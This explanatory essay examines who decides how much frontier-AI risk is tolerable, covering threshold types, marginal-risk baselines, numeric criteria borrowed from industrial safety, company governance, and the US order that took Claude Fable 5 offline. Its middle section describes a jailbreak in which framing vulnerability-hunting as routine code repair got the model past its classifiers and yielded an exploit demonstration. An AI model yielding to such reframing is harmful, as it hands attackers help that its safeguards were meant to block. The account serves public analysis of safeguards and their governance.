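# Who decides how much risk from a frontier AI model is tolerable?

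## What is being decided when someone sets a tolerable level of risk?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, which people use to write, program, search and do research. The same abilities are useful to people who want to do harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps both engineers who fix them and criminals who exploit them. Models can also cause harm that no user intends, for instance by giving bad medical advice.

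No developer can eliminate these risks and still release a useful model, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In 2026, AI companies, governments, cloud providers, large customers and outside researchers share that decision without settled rules. Each has some decision right, meaning a recognised or practical power to set, change or overrule a limit on a model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, calculates it by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the results over a stated period. On this measure, a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths a year. The result applies to a model in a particular setting, so if the users,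 tools or safeguards change, the risk changes too, even when the model stays the same.

### The decisions inside a release

A company that releases a model makes several decisions, which can be months apart. The earliest is whether its own staff may use the model, and with access to which systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse for external deployment.

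A company can release a model externally through trusted access, which gives the model or its restricted abilities only to selected and vetted users, or through general access, which lets anyone sign up. The company also chooses safeguards, which are measures that reduce misuse or accidents, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or identity checks. Hostile users use jailbreaks to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works broadly, while a narrow one works only in particular cases.

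The decision also depends on whether the developer can recall the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards when something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do neither, so the decision to publish has to cover every later use as well.

Any of these restrictions can be called a "deployment limit." A model can be tolerable under one limit and intolerable under another. A strong hacking model poses a very different risk when it is available only to fifty vetted security firms than when it is in a free app, so whether a model is safe enough cannot be judged without specifying who can use it and with which safeguards.

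### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

There are two main ways to state the limit of tolerable risk. A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm above which the risk counts as too high. For example, it might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

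AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which they publish in safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, if Astra has suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. The finding obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, but it includes no estimate of how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

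*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the main developers' cyber thresholds and finds the same pattern at seven companies. Some thresholds are more exact than others. The start-up Magic, for example, set one at the point where its model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Meta is the exception to the pattern because it begins with outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and works back to the abilities that would enable them, though it attaches no probabilities to those outcomes.

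Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the trade-off between the two approaches. Risk thresholds are more principled, because they refer directly to what people care about. A model's ability is only one of the factors that lead to harm, along with the number of capable attackers and how quickly their targets repair flaws. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that when a threshold isn't tied to a concrete harm scenario, it becomes hard to justify any particular safeguard or to say how strong it should be. A threshold in units of harm would also let a company compare its biological and cyber risks, and let outsiders dispute the number.

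Using a risk threshold requires someone to estimate the risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little data, and a threshold is of little use if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A company eager to release a model can also choose assumptions that put its estimate below the threshold. Few companies would want to publish a number of tolerable deaths. A capability test is much easier to run. For example, a tester can give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes.

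Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to work out where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part as risk estimates improve.

This seems right, but companies have largely skipped the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. Without that step, a capability threshold rests on the judgement of whoever wrote it, and the company can revise it. OpenAI set out to revise its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, proposed a more binding approach that sorts expected harm into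 categories and fixes the response to each in advance.

Risk estimation has improved somewhat since 2024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and estimates each one without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. It then estimates the same steps with AI in use, and the difference is the model's contribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as phishing and ransomware against small firms. Those crimes have long records, but estimates for attacks without precedent depend much more heavily on expert opinion.

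### Added to what?

Safety engineers distinguish the risk before any safeguards from residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place. A release decision should be based on residual risk, and therefore on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

AI developers also increasingly use marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond some baseline. This is reasonable, since criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and nobody should attribute all of that fraud to the newest model. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the threshold states the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

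But the answer depends on the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several options, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to either a world without modern AI or a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. It found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they refer to.

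The argument for the second baseline is that one more model with a dangerous ability adds very little risk if that ability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it. Strict safeguards on the new model would burden honest users while attackers used other models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. Several of those frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

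Williams and colleagues doubt that this leaves total risk unchanged. A company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. Accidents increase with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model leads to more of them even if the first is just as bad. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. And if every company compares itself with the others, each small increase in risk looks harmless while the total keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope when it is applied to open-weight models. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

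European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle known by its French initials as GAMAB, "globally at least as good". A new rail signalling system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. However, it usually replaces an existing system, whereas a new AI model is usually added to those already in circulation.

Both baselines are useful. Comparison with a world without AI shows how much danger AI has brought so far, while comparison with a world that has rival models shows how much good it would do to hold back this one. It is a mistake to conclude that AI has brought little danger because holding back one model would do little good.

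### Where other industries get their numbers

Regulators in some older industries state risk thresholds as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 criterion limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A public body sets the number in both cases, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators would be the most legitimate source of risk thresholds for AI too.

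The clearest example of the reasoning behind such numbers comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of some benefit, on condition that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

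HSE puts the lower boundary for any one person's risk of death at 1 in a million a year. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society". Under a separate criterion for disasters, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at once intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

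Political judgment and negotiation helped set these figures. The disaster criterion goes back to a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. The framework grew out of HSE's work on nuclear power stations, which HSE revised in response to public comment. HSE says the boundaries came from "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what the people affected value. It also stresses that they are guidelines, and that the disaster criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites.

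### One estimate, two verdicts

An example, in which all the figures for the model are invented, shows what people can and cannot settle with such numbers. Suppose that in a country of 340 million people the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 is 0.10% a year, and that releasing a new model, with its safeguards in place, would raise it to 0.15%. No one can measure such a chance this precisely today, but suppose that someone could and that everyone accepted the result.

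The model adds 0.05 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,000, to the annual risk. Multiplying that by 10,000 deaths gives 5 expected deaths a year, or about 1.5 in 100 million per person if spread evenly over the population. HSE wrote its criteria for other hazards, so using them here is only an illustration.

| HSE criterion | Limit per year | The invented model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
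| Individual risk, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 in 100,000,000 | Passes, about 68 times below |
| Individual risk, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 100,000,000 | Passes, about 6,800 times below |
| Single event killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Fails, 2.5 times above |

The model's risk is intolerable under the disaster criterion, although it is so low under the individual criteria that a regulator would pay it little attention. The table is lenient, because the disaster criterion starts at 50 deaths and this event would kill 200 times as many people. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the deaths, the limit would be 1 in a million, and the model's risk would be 500 times that limit.

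Cost-benefit analysis gives a third answer. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million and set higher values for risks that people are especially averse to. At the basic rate, preventing 5 expected deaths a year is worth about £5 million a year, which would not justify a very expensive safeguard.

These calculations are all correct. The individual criteria limit each person's share of the risk, and a danger spread over 340 million people gives nobody a large share. The disaster criterion exists because a society may mind one event with 10,000 deaths far more than the same number of deaths scattered over many years. Better measurement would make the 0.15% figure more precise, but somebody would still have to choose which of these concerns should prevail.

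The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict again. Suppose rival models had already raised the chance of the attack from 0.10% to 0.14%. Compared with a world without AI, the new model and its rivals together add 0.05 points and fail the disaster criterion. But if the baseline already includes the rivals, the new model adds only 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000 a year, and passes easily. Five companies could each justify releasing a model this way, and together they would add the same 0.05 points that failed the criterion.

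## What happened when the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and three days later the US government barred the company from letting foreign nationals use it without a licence. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the model off for everybody for almost three weeks. Amazon's researchers had found the flaw that led to the order. The companies and the government had no agreed rule for how serious a flaw must be before a model is taken off the market.

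### One model under two limits

In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June the company released two products that share one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with much stronger safeguards.

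The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block requests or answers that look like dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

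Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring. Anthropic also said that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests frontier models), private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

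### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the safeguards. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on the technique, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's exchanges with the government, according to a source in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

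One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Business Standard. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5, though Anthropic's other models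 stayed online.

It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic about its findings before it told the government. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that Anthropic asked an outside expert to review Amazon's report and that the administration learned of the flaw "later", which suggests that Anthropic heard first. But Kahn added that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted the company. Axios' sources began their account with Amazon's call to officials. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), described the document as the White House's report, which might mean that Anthropic received it through the government. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but it did not say who had supplied it.

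Accounts also differ on whether the government objected before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. The think tank CEPA described Fable 5 as a model that the government had reviewed and cleared. That claim is stronger than the evidence for it, because the government can test a model without approving it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models", which could mean a request before the launch. However, in Axios' fuller account, officials tried unsuccessfully on Friday, three days after the release, to have the model pulled, so the official may have been describing that attempt.

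### Is using a model an export?

US export rules allow the Commerce Department to send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says these letters usually cover specific counterparties, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

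Lutnick cited two main legal provisions. The regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 restricts exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in countries of concern could obtain or use the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he restricted access for foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

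The harder legal question is whether a chatbot user receives an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model's parameters, design or source code. The Harvard essay notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that it held in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's answers as a release of the model.

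The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. In response, the essay compares the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs, the form of software a computer runs, even though someone can, with much effort, use them to reconstruct the source code. At least one lawyer found the order less weak. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

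In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority and technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether it had consulted other agencies and the public before imposing controls on an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

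Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers based in Canada who are Canadian, sued the government on 23 June. It called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion wanted the court to set the order aside, and Anthropic was not a party to the case (The Next Web, 2026). Legion disputed in its complaint that cloud access is a release under export law. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. The case therefore did not settle whether using a model counts as an export.

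### How serious was the jailbreak?

The most detailed independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. She described the paper's method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

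A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. Moussouris accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was a real bypass, since defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws in this way. She thought no one could meaningfully block the behaviour without making the model worse for defence.

Anthropic made a similar argument, citing its own tests. It said the flaws described in the report were minor and that weaker models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. In its view, the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of Mythos's unusual hacking abilities.

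About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as Kahn reported. The letter shows how much defenders valued the model, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, though Anthropic had chosen her as the reviewer. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested her involvement had inflamed the dispute.

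Officials offered much less technical detail. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that officials would not have intervened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI official, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier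 models.

Anthropic and the administration seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic assessed marginal risk. It compared the jailbreak with what people could already do using other models and concluded that it added nothing dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, which suggests that the administration was more concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards. On that view, even a jailbreak that produced nothing harmful could be a warning that a worse one would follow.

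The public evidence favours Anthropic's side of the argument about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic named the models that could reproduce the results, and an outside expert who had read the paper largely agreed with it. But a later Anthropic post on its safeguards counts against the company's description of the work as routine defence. The post lists exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block, and the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report seems to belong in that category. The flaw may have been easy to exploit with any model, but the safeguards appear to have let through something that Anthropic meant them to stop.

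Anthropic also objected to the way the government had acted. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based on law and technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

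### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick's permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), but it did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, although it was more capable and had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users by name.

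Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company said that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

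The 99% figure covers only one technique, not jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how many more. This partly bears out Moussouris's warning. Anthropic could block the behaviour after all, but doing so made the model less useful to honest programmers.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account does not show whether CAISI held this opinion before the order. If the account is accurate, the testing body that Kessler cited thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce acted.

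Anthropic made several commitments to the government as well:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
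- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick's list of conditions was shorter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Kessler later extended the warning to other developers, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary model-sharing process in the president's 2 June executive order.

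### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that there was no common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Software engineers already rate ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent for AI, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

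The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its initial level.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
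| Breadth | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

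Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, an assessor cannot lower the initial level but can raise it, for example when the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or when no quick repair is possible.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

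By this reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match the results. The scale favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute because it compares each jailbreak with the tools already available. Its weakness is that those tools include rival models, so a jailbreak's score falls as other developers release more capable systems. A low score for the present jailbreak would also do little to reassure officials who worry about the capabilities a future jailbreak might unlock in Mythos.

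In the same post, Anthropic applied the draft scale to other hypothetical and historical jailbreaks. It plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to new reports, and has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. To collect reports, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies, and invited researchers to look for new cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

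## Who has the last word inside an AI company?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and only the board can reverse him. The company's safety experts advise him but cannot stop him. He also decides on changes to the policy those experts apply, unless the board objects.

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. That document uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability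 and severity of several of these harms, but the document gives no figure for the probability OpenAI would accept.

### From the first test to the signature

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available tools, to match roughly what an attacker who defeated the safeguards would have. They decide in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

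The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. It decides whether the model has reached one of two levels. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a deeper investigation by human experts, laboratories or outside evaluators.

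If a model has reached a threshold, staff then write a report on its safeguards, listing the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, the group should keep such demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can.

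The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final word within the group. Members who oppose a release that Leadership wants therefore still depend on Leadership for reappointment.

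Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees his decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as its chair. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require either to approve a release beforehand, so the board's power is mainly to reverse a release after it happens. That would be of little use for an open-weight model, because the company cannot take back weights that others have downloaded.

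Ordinary employees also have a small role. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework.

OpenAI added more checkpoints in 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. The company also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear how many of these reviews either body sees.

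### Who can change the rules?

Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the same process as a release. The advisory group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse him. The chief executive can therefore change the framework that is meant to constrain his own decisions.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more formal procedure for changes. The advisory group, several named executives and the company's leadership can propose them, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It promises to publish these changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so outsiders can learn that a rule has been weakened only after the change.

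A company can also change how a framework works without rewriting it. In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks from its strongest models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iXBT's *OpenAI has disbanded its extreme AI risk team* (2026). Other teams took over the work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI said the framework remained the basis of its approach. The testing may be just as good as before, but OpenAI no longer has a team that works only on the worst cases and would have an obvious reason to complain if the company neglected them.

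Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shared the release decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. This gave the board a vote before the rules changed, whereas OpenAI's board has to step in to reverse a change. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year was vaguer about whose objection would count. It required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release.

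### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. To lower them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly admit that it is making the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

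The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. If five companies have strong safeguards and a sixth releases a similar model with almost none, each of the five could weaken its safeguards to just above the sixth's level and still keep its promise to be more protective. The condition that total risk must not rise meaningfully protects better, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

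When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require a public announcement when this consideration decides the outcome. A competitor's release could therefore make a safeguard that looked necessary last year seem excessive, without OpenAI ever invoking the clause written for that situation.

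Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

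This argument is serious, and it may be correct for any one company at a given time. But every company near the frontier can make it, and when the race is close, none of them has a significant lead. The promise to pause is therefore weakest when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Williams and colleagues question whether a company can verify a rival's safeguards, and similar doubts apply to its estimate of how far ahead it is.

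In 2026, OpenAI paused important training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September, while Anthropic was competing closely with it. This is some evidence that a company can stop, at least briefly, despite close competition. We can't tell from either pause whether a company would stop for six months.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. It cited its September pause, which it said it had made despite the competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it* (2026).

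### How the frameworks score

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers in 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible. For each company, they recorded a score on every criterion, along with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

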